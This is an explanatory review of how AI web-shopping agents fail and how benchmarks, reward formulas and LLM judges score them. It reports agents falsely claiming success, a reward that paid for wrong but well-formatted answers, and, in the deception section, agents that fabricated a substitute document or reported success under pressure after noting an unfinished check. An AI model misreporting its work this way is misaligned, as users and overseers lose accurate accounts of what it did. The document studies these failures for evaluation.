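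Among 1,730 failed runs, Advani separated "false success", where the agent claimed to have completed the action, from "honest failure", where it admitted it could not or passed the customer to a person. False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged or corrected false claims. Telecom was the only domain with this check, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

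The rate also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model wrote long reasoning before it answered, but used it to justify why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani identified false claims by matching phrases such as "has been processed", and human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of 200 sampled labels. These agents did not use websites, so the percentages may not apply to web shopping.

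Yin and colleagues created a similar situation on websites. They ran each of 519 tasks on a normal copy of a site and again after making a change that a competent user could detect and work around. In one group of changes, the site received a forged success message although the server had saved nothing. Text-based agents failed 70% of these runs.

In one run, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a copy of Amazon, received the forged reply and ended the run at the fifth step without checking the order's status. The same agent completed the task on the normal site. Its mistake was less serious than claiming to have placed an order after seeing an error message, since it had some evidence that the return had gone through. But it relied on a confirmation of its click instead of opening the order page, which would have shown the actual result.

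Across all the changed sites, 75% of the text-based agents' classified failures were runs that the agent declared finished while a change the task required was missing. Some of these may not be false reports, because an agent can end a run without claiming success. The sites were deliberately faulty, so such failures should be less common on ordinary shopping sites.

People using agents for other work report the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3% of the failures users described involved an agent misreporting its own actions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The agent had changed the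 default, but the page still requested only 100 results.

### When "not found" and "cheapest" are justified

An agent needs more evidence to make a claim about a whole shop than about one product. It can confirm that a jacket is waterproof from the jacket's product page, but it must see more than one page to confirm that the shop has no waterproof jacket for under $80.

Suppose fifty jackets remain after filtering, and each independently has a 5% chance of being waterproof. If the agent opens ten and none is waterproof, there is a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ chance, or about 87%, that at least one of the other forty is. The agent therefore has little reason to stop there and report that none exists. If it opens forty-five and none is waterproof, the chance that at least one of the remaining five is drops to about 23%.

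To justify "this shop has no suitable jacket", the agent's search should meet three conditions:

- Its search words and filters did not exclude suitable jackets, for instance those whose colour the shop lists as "midnight" instead of navy.
- It went through every page of the remaining results.
- It ruled out each jacket on evidence about that jacket, and opened the product page whenever the result card left a constraint open.

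An agent that receives silently shortened pages may believe that it has met the third condition when it has not.

Checking that an item is the "cheapest" can require less searching. Suppose the agent has found a suitable jacket that costs $74 in navy, size M, and each result card shows the price of its jacket's cheapest version. The agent can sort the results by price and check only the jackets whose cards show less than $74, because every version of the others costs at least that much. Without sorting, the agent would have to look at every card.

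An agent can set up a search correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes an agent that had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent applied the right filters and sorted by price, but chose a car even though the filtered results showed a cheaper one.

The verifier in that study, an automatic judge that compares an agent's claims with its screenshots, has a separate rule for reports that something is absent. It accepts such a report as a "supported inference from absence" if no page in the record shows the item and the item is not commonly known to exist. For example, an agent may report that a business has no online booking if no booking option appears on any of those pages.

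The verifier counts it as an error, called an *omission*, if the agent skipped something that it needed to see and that is commonly known to exist. In the study's example, an agent had to name the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference. The conference has two divisions, and the agent checked only one. It may have named the right team by luck, but its evidence could not rule out a higher-ranked team in the other division.

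This rule works well when the judge knows what a complete search would cover. It is harder to apply to a shop's stock, because it is not common knowledge whether a shop sells waterproof navy jackets for under $80. An agent that looked at one page of results and found none could seem to satisfy both parts of the rule. For shopping, a judge would also need to know how many results there were and how many the agent ruled out.

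Some benchmarks include tasks that have no solution. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks in several languages, requires the answer "N/A" for these. Such tasks can expose an agent that invents a solution, but an agent that gives up immediately would also give the right answer. To distinguish a careful search from giving up early, evaluators have to examine the agent's steps or include similar tasks that do have a solution.

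Agents also make the opposite error. Lyu and colleagues found that OpenAI's deep research system sometimes reported a matching product when none existed. Google's Gemini system more often reported that it had found no match and suggested approximate alternatives.

An agent that cannot finish the search can still report accurately on the part it completed: "I checked 12 of the 50 jackets, and none was listed as waterproof." The user can then decide whether to continue.

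### Wrong answers after the evidence was found

Sometimes an agent receives the right fact and still misreports it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes an agent that was summarising an image-captioning model. It opened a research abstract that gave a 2.8% improvement on one measure, but told the user the improvement was 6.2%.

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem in questions with several parts. To answer a typical question, the agent has to collect a list of events, people or dates from different pages of a website. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, WebExplorer-8B, and tested it on 150 questions.

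They counted a run as complete if the agent gave a final answer in a readable format, and as accurate if a language model judged the whole answer correct. With the mix of training data that produced the most finished runs, completion rose from 50.7% to 96.0%, while accuracy rose from 22.0% to 33.3%. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of questions:

| Result | Before training | After training |
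|---|---|---|
| Finished with a fully correct answer | 33 | 50 |
| Finished with an incorrect or incomplete answer | 43 | 94 |
| No final answer | 74 | 6 |

Training added 17 correct answers and 51 that were wrong or incomplete. Some of those 51 were still useful, since the average score for partly correct answers rose from 0.25 to 0.45 out of 1. But users can recognize a missing answer as a failure more easily than a neatly formatted one that is wrong or incomplete.

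The training reward may have encouraged this. It gave credit for correctness, but also for the format of an answer and for productive use of the tools. In one run, the agent received a reward of 0.8 for an answer that scored zero for correctness, and it would have received less for not answering.

Many wrong answers came from stopping early. Of the trained agent's 100 runs without a fully correct answer, 39 ended with at least half of the allowed rounds unused and less than 60% of the required items found.

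In 18%, which may overlap with the early stops, the agent had retrieved at least 80% of the relevant facts but did not include them in the answer. A related version of the agent, trained only on questions that people had checked, had to list the submission deadlines for eight parts of a 2002 conference. It found different dates for several of them but gave October 21, 2001 for all eight. In the jacket task, an agent might read four specification tables correctly and then report the same waterproof rating for all four jackets.

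A "Not found" answer can be wrong for the same reason. One agent was asked who held editorial roles in a database-research organisation between 2010 and 2015. It repeatedly retrieved pages naming people in relevant roles, but it answered "Not found" for all six years because those pages did not use the exact title it was searching for.

The researchers also quadrupled the amount of text the model could take in. The agent then finished 99.3% of runs, but its accuracy fell slightly, to 32.0%. Keeping more evidence in view was therefore not enough to make the agent report it correctly.

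### Hallucination, overconfidence or deception

Researchers use all three words for false reports, but each describes something different and needs different evidence.

A *hallucination* is usually a statement that a model makes without a basis in its input, though many researchers also include statements that contradict the evidence. The term doesn't explain why the model made the statement. To identify a hallucination, a reviewer compares the agent's message with a full record of what the agent observed. The verifier study automated this comparison for runs on the benchmark Online-Mind2Web and counted an average of 0.9 hallucinations per run for the small agent Fara-7B and 0.4 for an agent running on GPT-5.

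*Overconfidence* means that an agent expresses more certainty than its accuracy justifies. One false report doesn't show overconfidence, because an agent that is right 95% of the time when it claims 95% certainty will still make mistakes. To detect it, a reviewer needs to compare the certainty expressed in many reports with how often those reports were correct.

Yin and colleagues provide rough evidence of this kind by treating "finished" as a claim of success. On the changed websites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that a text-based agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. Four of the six agents declared almost every run finished. The two running on Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did so in only about 65% of their runs, but more than half of the runs they declared finished had still failed.

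*Deception* requires evidence that the agent had registered the truth and then told the user something else. *DecepEval* (2026) tests for this by adding pressure to report success. In one security task with instructions urging it to proceed, the agent could not reach the resource it needed and correctly noted that it had not completed the required check, but it still reported success. In all three types of task, agents misreported more often with such pressure than without it. These results are stronger evidence of deception than a false statement alone, although an agent told to report success may partly be following instructions.

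*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that, when they could not obtain a document, wrote a substitute, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. A simple misreading is unlikely to explain these steps.

An agent's later explanation is poor evidence of what happened. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) describes an agent that ordered 72 unwanted eggs and later suggested that it had misread the egg line on the user's shopping list, although the list had no egg line.

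These shopping cases show unsupported claims but not deception. In the WebStep run where UI-TARS added a dress to the cart without checking its warranty, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the dress had the required warranty, and nothing in the record suggests that it believed otherwise. The agent that recommended the lizard repellent may not have noticed that the details it had received did not confirm its claims. The evidence for deception would be stronger if an agent wrote "this jacket is only water-repellent" in its reasoning and then told the user that the jacket was waterproof.

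## How errors are classified and partial success is scored

An agent that buys the right jacket in the wrong size has completed most of the task correctly, but the user can't wear the jacket. A benchmark can give such a run partial credit or count it as a failure, and this choice affects which agent scores higher.

### The WebShop reward

Yao and colleagues wrote a partial-credit formula for WebShop that other shopping benchmarks have since reused. When the agent presses Buy, the software calculates a reward *r* between 0 and 1:

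r = r_type × ( |U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1(y_price ≤ u_price) ) / ( |U_att| + |U_opt| + 1 )

- U_att is the set of attributes the user asked for, and Y_att is the set that the purchased product has.
- U_opt is the set of options the user asked for, and Y_opt is the set that comes with the purchase.
- The vertical bars count the members of a set, and ∩ picks out the members that two sets share.
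- u_price is the user's price limit and y_price is the price paid. The term 1(y_price ≤ u_price) equals 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't.
- r_type is a factor that lowers the reward if the agent bought an obviously different type of product.

The jacket request has two attributes, two options and a price limit. Suppose the agent finds a jacket that has both attributes and is within the limit at $74, but buys it in L and black, so both options are wrong. The type factor is 1, so the reward is (2 + 0 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6.

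Yao and colleagues report two figures based on these rewards. The *task score* is the average reward multiplied by 100, and the *success rate* is the share of runs with a reward of exactly 1. The black jacket in L counts as 60 out of 100 in the task score and as zero in the success rate. Any product that meets all the conditions can earn the full reward, even if it isn't the one the instruction was based on.

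The type factor stops an agent from earning full marks for the wrong kind of product. Butter and plant-based meat, for instance, can both be cruelty-free and come in packs of two. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the factor's values, which come from WebShop's software. The factor is 1 if the purchased product and the target share a search query, at least two levels of their category path, or more than 20% of their title keywords. Otherwise it is 0.5, and it falls to 0.1 or 0 when the titles have almost nothing in common. A navy, waterproof, hooded dog coat in M for $30 meets all five conditions of the jacket request, but with a factor of 0.5 it would earn only 0.5, nearly as much as the right jacket in the wrong size and colour.

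The attribute count relies on labels that the researchers attached to products in advance. One WebShop task is to buy shoes that are "good in rain weather", and its hidden label is "waterproof". A water-repellent pair would lose a point even if it suited the user. The opposite mistake is possible in ShopSimulator, where the software searches a product's title and description for any requested attribute missing from its labels. A jacket described as "not waterproof" could therefore earn the point for waterproofing.

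### What partial credit and success rates hide

Suppose two agents each handle ten jacket requests. One buys the right jacket every time but always in the wrong size and color, so its users have to return all ten. The other makes six perfect purchases and buys nothing in the other four runs. Both have a task score of 60, but the first agent's success rate is 0% and the second's is 60%.

Partial credit also weights all conditions equally. A jacket that is only water-repellent but otherwise correct scores (1 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 0.8, more than the waterproof jacket in L and black. Yet the user may be able to exchange the waterproof jacket for the right size and colour, whereas the other jacket isn't waterproof in any size or colour. A single unmet condition also lowers the score less in longer requests, by 0.2 if there are five conditions and by 0.1 if there are ten.

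The success rate doesn't show partial progress, which matters especially to developers. If a new version of an agent meets four of a task's five conditions where the old one met two, its success rate doesn't change. The same problem arises in training, where a model that receives a reward of 1 for a perfect purchase and 0 for anything else gets no signal that it is improving until it makes a perfect purchase. ShopSimulator therefore also uses partial rewards.

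ShopSimulator is a Chinese-language simulated shop with more than 1.3 million products from the online retailer Taobao. Wang and colleagues keep WebShop's formula as a "loose" reward and add a "strict" one, which multiplies the parts instead of adding them:

r_strict = r_type × ( |U_att ∩ Y_att| / |U_att| ) × ( |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| / |U_opt| ) × 1(y_price ≤ u_price)

The next table applies both formulas to possible jacket purchases, all with a type factor of 1.

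| Purchase | Loose reward | Strict reward | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five conditions met | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Black instead of navy | 0.8 | 0.5 | no |
| Water-repellent instead of waterproof | 0.8 | 0.5 | no |
| Costs $84 | 0.8 | 0 | no |
| L and black | 0.6 | 0 | no |
| Water-repellent and black | 0.6 | 0.25 | no |

The strict reward is closer to a buyer's view because it falls quickly as a purchase misses more conditions. However, it also depends on how the conditions are grouped. The last two purchases each miss two conditions, but only the jacket in L and black gets zero, because both of its mistakes are in the options. Few buyers would consider it the worse purchase for that reason.

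Models with nearly the same average loose reward can have very different success rates. When the user stated the whole request at the start, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from 2025, had average loose rewards of 63.9 and 63.8 out of 100, but success rates of 40.8% and 31.9%.

Wang and colleagues also tested which reward works better for training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning in four settings. The user either stated the request at once or revealed it in conversation, and the agent either did or did not receive a profile of the user's preferences.

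| Setting | Success after training on loose reward | Success after training on strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full request, no profile | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Conversation, no profile | 18.6% | 22.3% |
| Request with profile | 33.0% | 38.4% |
| Conversation with profile | 28.4% | 28.3% |

They conclude that the strict reward is better in all four settings, although its success rate was higher in only three and tied in the fourth. They attribute the advantage to multiplication, which they say directs training towards the conditions the model handles worst, here mainly options. In the setting with the largest gain, the share of correct options was 42% with the loose reward and 47% with the strict one.

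*Mind2Web 2* (2025), which scores long answers by search agents, gives partial credit for separate items but not for a single item that is partly right. The researchers wrote a tree of criteria for each of the 130 tasks, with 50 entries on average. A branch scores 0 if any of its *critical* criteria fails. Otherwise, it gets the average score of its non-critical criteria, or 1 if it has none.

In one task, the agent must choose five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, so exceeding it reduces the whole score to 0. Each piece counts separately, and a wardrobe, for example, earns credit only if it meets all its conditions. Under similar rules, the jacket in L and black would score 0. An order for four garments with one in the wrong size would score 0.75, or 0 if the order went over budget.

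Even with this method, agents can rank differently by average partial score than by success rate. Perplexity Deep Research had a slightly higher partial score than Grok DeepSearch (0.42 against 0.40) but a lower success rate (15% against 18%). These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so neither ranking is reliable.

A strict success rate can also count a good purchase as a failure. In ShoppingBench, the simulated shop based on Lazada, Wang and colleagues compare each recommendation with one reference product. The agent gets one point for a sufficiently similar title, one for a price in the right range and one for each matching feature, and it succeeds only with full marks. A jacket that met all five of the user's conditions could fail because its title differed too much from the reference jacket's.

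### How studies classify failures

Researchers label failed runs to learn why they failed, and their labeling methods vary as much as their scoring methods. *WebSuite* (2024), an early attempt, tested individual actions as well as whole tasks. It divided the actions into operational (clicking, typing, selecting), navigational (using menus) and informational (finding, filtering, filling in). Software then used the logs to trace each failure to an action.

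Testing actions separately showed that an agent could have a basic skill and still fail at tasks that need it. Natbot, a simple agent from 2022, typed correctly in all 24 typing trials but filled in information successfully in only 3 of 16 trials.

Chen, Wiseman and Dhingra (2024), in *ChatShop*, changed WebShop so that the agent starts with only a product type and a price limit, and has to ask the shopper for the rest. They used GPT-4 to label failed runs with five types of error:

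- The agent lost track of something the shopper had said.
- It misunderstood a requirement.
- It gathered too little information.
- It repeated a question or a search.
- The shopper misled it.

A run could have several of these labels, and the researchers checked a small subset by hand.

For *Mind2Web 2*, people labelled answers to 30 tasks using seven error categories. Two cover incomplete answers, where the agent either says it couldn't find something or leaves out part of what the task required. A third covers answers that visibly break the task's conditions or contain obvious factual errors. The other four concern sources: a missing source, an invalid link, an irrelevant page, and a relevant page that the agent misreported.

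ShopSimulator's labels apply to single actions. Wang and colleagues drew up the categories from a few runs and had GPT-5 apply them to failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4. In nearly 80% of the errors at the Buy step, the agent bought a product without confirming important details or after the shopper had rejected it.

The agent's instructions may have caused some of these errors. The agent was not supposed to buy if the shopper refused, but it was also supposed to buy the most suitable product before the conversation ran out, without needing to confirm. If it followed the second instruction, its purchase could be labeled an error for breaking the first.

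The table compares these methods with those of the studies discussed in earlier sections.

| Study | What receives a label | Failures examined | Who assigns labels | Several labels for one run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, Online-Mind2Web | a failed run | about 116, by Operator | researchers | apparently not |
| Wang and colleagues, ShoppingBench | a failed run | 60, by GPT-4.1 | researchers | apparently not |
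| Yu and colleagues, Shopping Companion | a failed run | 69, by GPT-5 | a language model | no |
| *Mind2Web 2* | a final answer | errors in answers to 30 tasks, by five systems and by people | people | yes |
| Chung and colleagues, WebStep | the point where a failed run departs from a successful one | up to about 4,800, by six agents | a program | one for each comparison |
| Wang and colleagues, ShopSimulator | a single action | failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | yes |
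| Chen and colleagues, ChatShop | a failed run | failed conversations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4 | yes |
| *WebSuite* | a single action | failures in 208 short trials for each of two agents, and in longer tasks | a program, from logs | yes |

The WebStep figure counts all failed runs, including any without a successful run to compare with. A failed run could get different labels depending on which successful run it is compared with.

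Some studies used predefined error categories, while others, such as Shopping Companion, derived theirs from the failures they recorded. Deriving categories this way can reveal unexpected problems, but a different set of failures might produce different categories.

The percentages also have different denominators. Xue and colleagues report shares of Operator's errors, while *Mind2Web 2* reports the share of tasks in which an error appears. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, 20 of them because of filters, and a newer version fails 10, six of them because of filters. The newer agent is much better with filters, since filter errors have fallen from 20% to 6% of tasks, but their share of failures has risen from 50% to 60%.

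### One mistake under eight schemes

In one WebStep run, UI-TARS chose a dress and said, without having checked, that it had a warranty. Only Chung and colleagues labelled this run. The other labels below come from applying the other studies' definitions to it.

| Scheme | Likely label for the dress | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| WebStep | premature commit | the agent added the dress before checking the warranty |
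| Online-Mind2Web | navigation error | it left out steps needed to compare the dresses |
| ShoppingBench | attribute mismatch | the dress lacks the two-year warranty |
| Shopping Companion | unverified attribute | the agent asserted a warranty that it had not confirmed |
| Mind2Web 2 | unsupported answer, or missing source | depends on whether the answer links to the dress's page |
| ShopSimulator | no detail confirmation | it bought without confirming an important detail |
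| ChatShop | insufficient information gathering | it decided on partial information |
| WebSuite | failure to find information | its clicks worked, but it never found the warranty |

Most of these labels are reasonable, because each describes a different aspect of the same event. The ShoppingBench label describes what was wrong with the product, the Shopping Companion label describes what the agent claimed, and the WebStep label describes when the agent stopped looking. The Online-Mind2Web label fits least well. Online-Mind2Web's main categories are filter and sorting errors, navigation errors and misunderstanding the task, and none of them is meant for an agent that opens a product page and doesn't read it.

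Pooling the studies' percentages would therefore produce meaningless totals. If three studies used the schemes of ShoppingBench, Shopping Companion and WebStep respectively to classify 100 failures each, all exactly like the dress, the first would report 100% attribute mismatches, the second 100% unverified attributes and the third 100% premature commits. Averaging these results would suggest three equally common problems, although all 300 agents had made the same mistake.

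To get comparable figures, researchers would have to label the same runs under a shared scheme that separately records the unmet condition, the missing check and the false claim. The dress example would then get three labels, one for each.

### What a headline failure rate means

In November 2026 the payments company Visa published a test of 22 shopping agents. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the agents had to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and that each made 15 shopping trips. About 57% of the trips succeeded, which implies a failure rate of about 43%, although the headline says the agents failed "nearly 50% of the time".

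The average covers 22 agents of very different quality, so someone choosing an agent would learn more from its own score. The best two, running on versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, succeeded 82% of the time. A Claude agent reached 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. The five most expensive models averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%.

These percentages don't fit 15 trips per agent, since 12 successes would give 80% and 13 would give 87%. They would fit 45 trips, so each agent may have made 15 trips for each product. In that case, the gap between the best agents and the Claude agent is three trips, which could easily be chance.

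The overall rate also combines two kinds of failed trip. Some agents bought the wrong product, which leaves the user with something to return, while others never suggested a suitable one, which mostly wastes time.

The test also measured how well an agent found out what a shopper needed, as well as how well it read product pages. Another AI agent played the shopper, with a list of needs such as a television with Dolby Vision, a 30-day return window and support for a child's games console. It volunteered only some of these, and the shopping agent had to ask about the rest. If the jacket's buyer had never mentioned a hood, an agent could have read every specification table in full and still bought a jacket without one.

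ChatShop's agents searched a product database instead of operating web pages, so their scores suggest how much unstated needs can matter. A GPT-4 agent given the full request had an average reward of 80 out of 100. When it was given only the product type and price limit, it scored 49 if it couldn't ask questions and 50 if it could choose to ask them. Chen and colleagues found that agents were often overconfident and decided after a brief exchange. When they made the agent alternate between questions and searches and reason in writing before each action, its score rose to 68.

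GPT-4 is an old model, and the effect varied among the newer models in ShopSimulator. When the shopper revealed the request in conversation instead of stating it at the start, GPT-5's success rate fell from 41% to 29%, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 30% to 38%. It is therefore unclear how much of Visa's 43% comes from needs the agents never discovered. To find out, the same agents would have to repeat the trips with every need stated at the start. The remaining failures would include unread specifications, wrong options and the other errors that can come from seeing only part of a page.

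## How success is judged from screenshots and answers

In a simulated shop, software can compare the agent's purchase with a hidden answer. A live shop has no such answer, because its stock changes and several products may suit the user. Researchers also can't check the shop's database to see what the agent ordered. People can review the record of each run, as they did for all 1,800 runs on Online-Mind2Web, but this is slow. Developers therefore often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the record and decides whether the agent completed the task.

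A judge makes a *false positive* error when it passes a failed run, such as one that ended with the water-repellent jacket. It makes a *false negative* error when it fails a successful run, for instance because it overlooked the screenshot showing that the agent had selected M. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it fails.

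The judge can also repeat the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent buys the water-repellent jacket without reading the specification table and reports that it is waterproof. The last screenshot is an order confirmation that shows the color navy, size M and a price of $74. A judge that sees only this screenshot has no evidence about whether the jacket is waterproof. If it also reads the agent's message, it sees the false claim but has nothing to check it against.

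### WebJudge's three steps

The judge that Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, called WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model lists the requirements stated in the task, without adding any of its own. For the jacket, these are the five constraints and the purchase itself.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3.
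3. The model receives the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure". The rule that filters must match the request exactly applies here.

WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final message, because some agents don't write one and the messages often contain false claims. This keeps those claims from affecting its verdict, but it also prevents WebJudge from detecting a false report. If an agent finds the right page but gives the user the wrong figure from it, WebJudge may still pass the run.

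The researchers compared WebJudge with three older methods, using people's verdicts on the Online-Mind2Web runs as the standard. They ran the judges on two models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, except for AgentTrek's judge, which they tested only with GPT-4o and on three of the six agents:

| Judge | What it receives | Agreement with people, GPT-4o | Agreement with people, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | last screenshot and actions | 79.4% | 79.5% |
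| AgentTrek's judge | screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning | 66.9% | not tested |
| WebVoyager's judge | all screenshots and the final message | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| WebJudge | selected screenshots and actions | 83.6% | 85.7% |

The judges from Autonomous Evaluation and WebVoyager agreed with people less often as runs grew longer. OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run. A judge that sees only the last screenshot misses most of what happened, but the full set is too much for it to process. WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even for runs of 80 steps.

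An agreement rate of about 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the runs failed. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed with people 61% of the time. On runs by the agent Browser Use, which succeeded on 30% of tasks, it would have agreed 70% of the time, while WebVoyager's judge running on GPT-4o agreed 71% of the time.

### False answers and WebVoyager's high scores

WebVoyager is a 2024 benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, and several companies have reported success rates close to 90% on it. Its judge receives the agent's final message and, by default, no more than the last 30 screenshots. It does not receive the list of actions.

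In its developers' own test, this judge's verdicts matched people's on 85% of 300 tasks. They matched less often on the newer agents' runs, partly because the agents' final messages contained false statements, which Xue and colleagues found to be a main reason. When an agent wrote that it had met a condition, the judge often accepted the claim and passed a failed run. Xue and colleagues suggest that the same weakness may have raised the scores companies reported.

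WebVoyager's tasks were also easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened one result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The drop from about 90% on WebVoyager to 61% or less on Online-Mind2Web therefore doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

### Fixed rules and language-model judges

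Benchmarks that run on copies of websites can use fixed rules instead of a judge, such as checking the agent's answer against an expected text. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by agents using four models on five benchmarks, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with those of the rules and of 12 LLM judges.

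*Precision* is the share of runs marked successful that did succeed, and *recall* is the share of successful runs that were marked successful. The rules for judging success had a precision of 84% but a recall of only 56%, so they rejected almost half of the successful runs. In one case, an agent correctly answered a question about the closest national park in a full sentence, but the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

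The LLM judges, by contrast, often passed runs that had failed. The most precise judge, which ran on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. Its recall was 83%. On tasks from WebArena, a GPT-4o agent had a success rate of 42% according to experts, 26% under the rules and 50% according to this judge. The agent also scored lower under the rules than one running on Qwen2.5-VL, although the experts rated the GPT-4o agent higher.

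Most of these judges saw the agent's reasoning and actions but only the last page. One shopping task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart, told the user so, and stopped. The judge passed the run and wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal, although the agent had neither bought it nor claimed to. In another run, an agent failed several times to apply a filter but wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this.

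The judges were especially poor at spotting side effects, such as buying extra products. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge with o4-mini on the same collection. Its precision was 82%, but it rejected many successful runs. The expert verdicts can also be disputed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, published in April 2026, reports that a reviewer checked 30 of the runs that the experts had marked successful and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

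### Separate scores for process and outcome

The same study's judge, the Universal Verifier, first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. In early versions, one model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, and the criteria tended to fit what the agent had done.

The verifier then scores every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. WebJudge gives each screenshot a single score, so it could discard a screenshot of the specification table that seems unimportant overall. The Universal Verifier can keep that screenshot as evidence for waterproofing. It scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots, and a difference between the two scores can reveal a false claim. The whole process took 65 model calls for one run with 47 screenshots.

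The result includes two separate verdicts. The *process score* is the number of points earned divided by the number available, and the researchers count 0.8 or more as a success. The *outcome* is a yes-or-no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Applied to the jacket, the study's rules give these results:

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought a suitable jacket | success | success |
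| It found a suitable jacket, but the shop required a login it didn't have, and it said so | success | failure |
| It bought the water-repellent jacket | loses points | failure |
| It bought a suitable jacket and a warranty nobody asked for | loses points | failure |

When the agent's claims and the screenshots disagree, the verifier relies on the screenshots. If a screenshot shows "Water-repellent" and the agent reports "waterproof", that is a *contradiction*. If the agent states a price that appears in no screenshot, that is a *fabrication*. Both count as failures, but a justified report that something is absent does not. An agent doesn't lose credit for leaving out a fact that the screenshots confirm.

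The researchers compared the outcome verdicts of three judges with human labels on two sets of runs by the small agent Fara-7B. Microsoft staff labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled 106 runs from Online-Mind2Web. The table gives false positive and false negative rates in per cent:

| Judge and model | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
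|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

With a newer model, the two older judges passed fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false positives in both sets but still rejected about a third of the successful runs.

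The verifier's results probably overstate its accuracy somewhat. The researchers developed it using the first set, and the second set uses labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The annotators' original labels disagreed with the verifier much more, and measured against them, its false negative rate was 62%. The annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. The published rates imply that the number of runs counted as successful fell from about 30 to about 17.

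Some of these changes were real corrections. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at parcel collection points because they sounded normal, then found that none of them appeared in the screenshots. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The study doesn't separate these cases from the real corrections, so the verifier's actual false negative rate on these runs could be between about a third and 62%.

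### Planted errors and judges that look for evidence

Researchers can avoid relying on disputed labels by planting errors themselves. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EverydayBench*, using reports that agents wrote for everyday tasks such as comparing products and planning trips. They took claims that a cited web page supported, altered the claim or its source, and checked whether three judges noticed.

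The simplest judge gave the whole report one score. The second used detailed criteria written for each task. The full judge also checked things like arithmetic automatically and compared claims with the cited pages. The jacket examples below are invented, and the figures are the percentage of planted errors caught:

| Planted error | Example with the jacket | Single score | Detailed criteria | Full judge |
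|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source from another website | a link to an unrelated site | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| Wrong page on the same website | a link to a different jacket | 78 | 86 | 89 |
| Changed value | $64 instead of $74 | 74 | 68 | 86 |
| Changed name | a slightly different model name | 74 | 80 | 91 |
| All 472 errors | | 81 | 83 | 91 |

All three judges caught nearly all the unrelated sources, but even the full judge missed one in seven changed values. It also flagged 12% of 120 unaltered claims. The comparison is incomplete because Huang and colleagues don't report this rate for the other two judges, and a judge that flagged every claim would catch every planted error. The test covers only what agents wrote about web pages, so it doesn't show how well a judge would detect the wrong size in a cart.

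Comparing claims with live pages is also a problem for shopping because the pages change. When Huang and colleagues scored the same reports again 30 days later, the average fell from 69% to 61% because of such changes. If an agent bought a jacket for $74 and the price later rose to $90, a judge that opened the page after the change could wrongly reject the purchase unless it had the screenshot from the time of the order.

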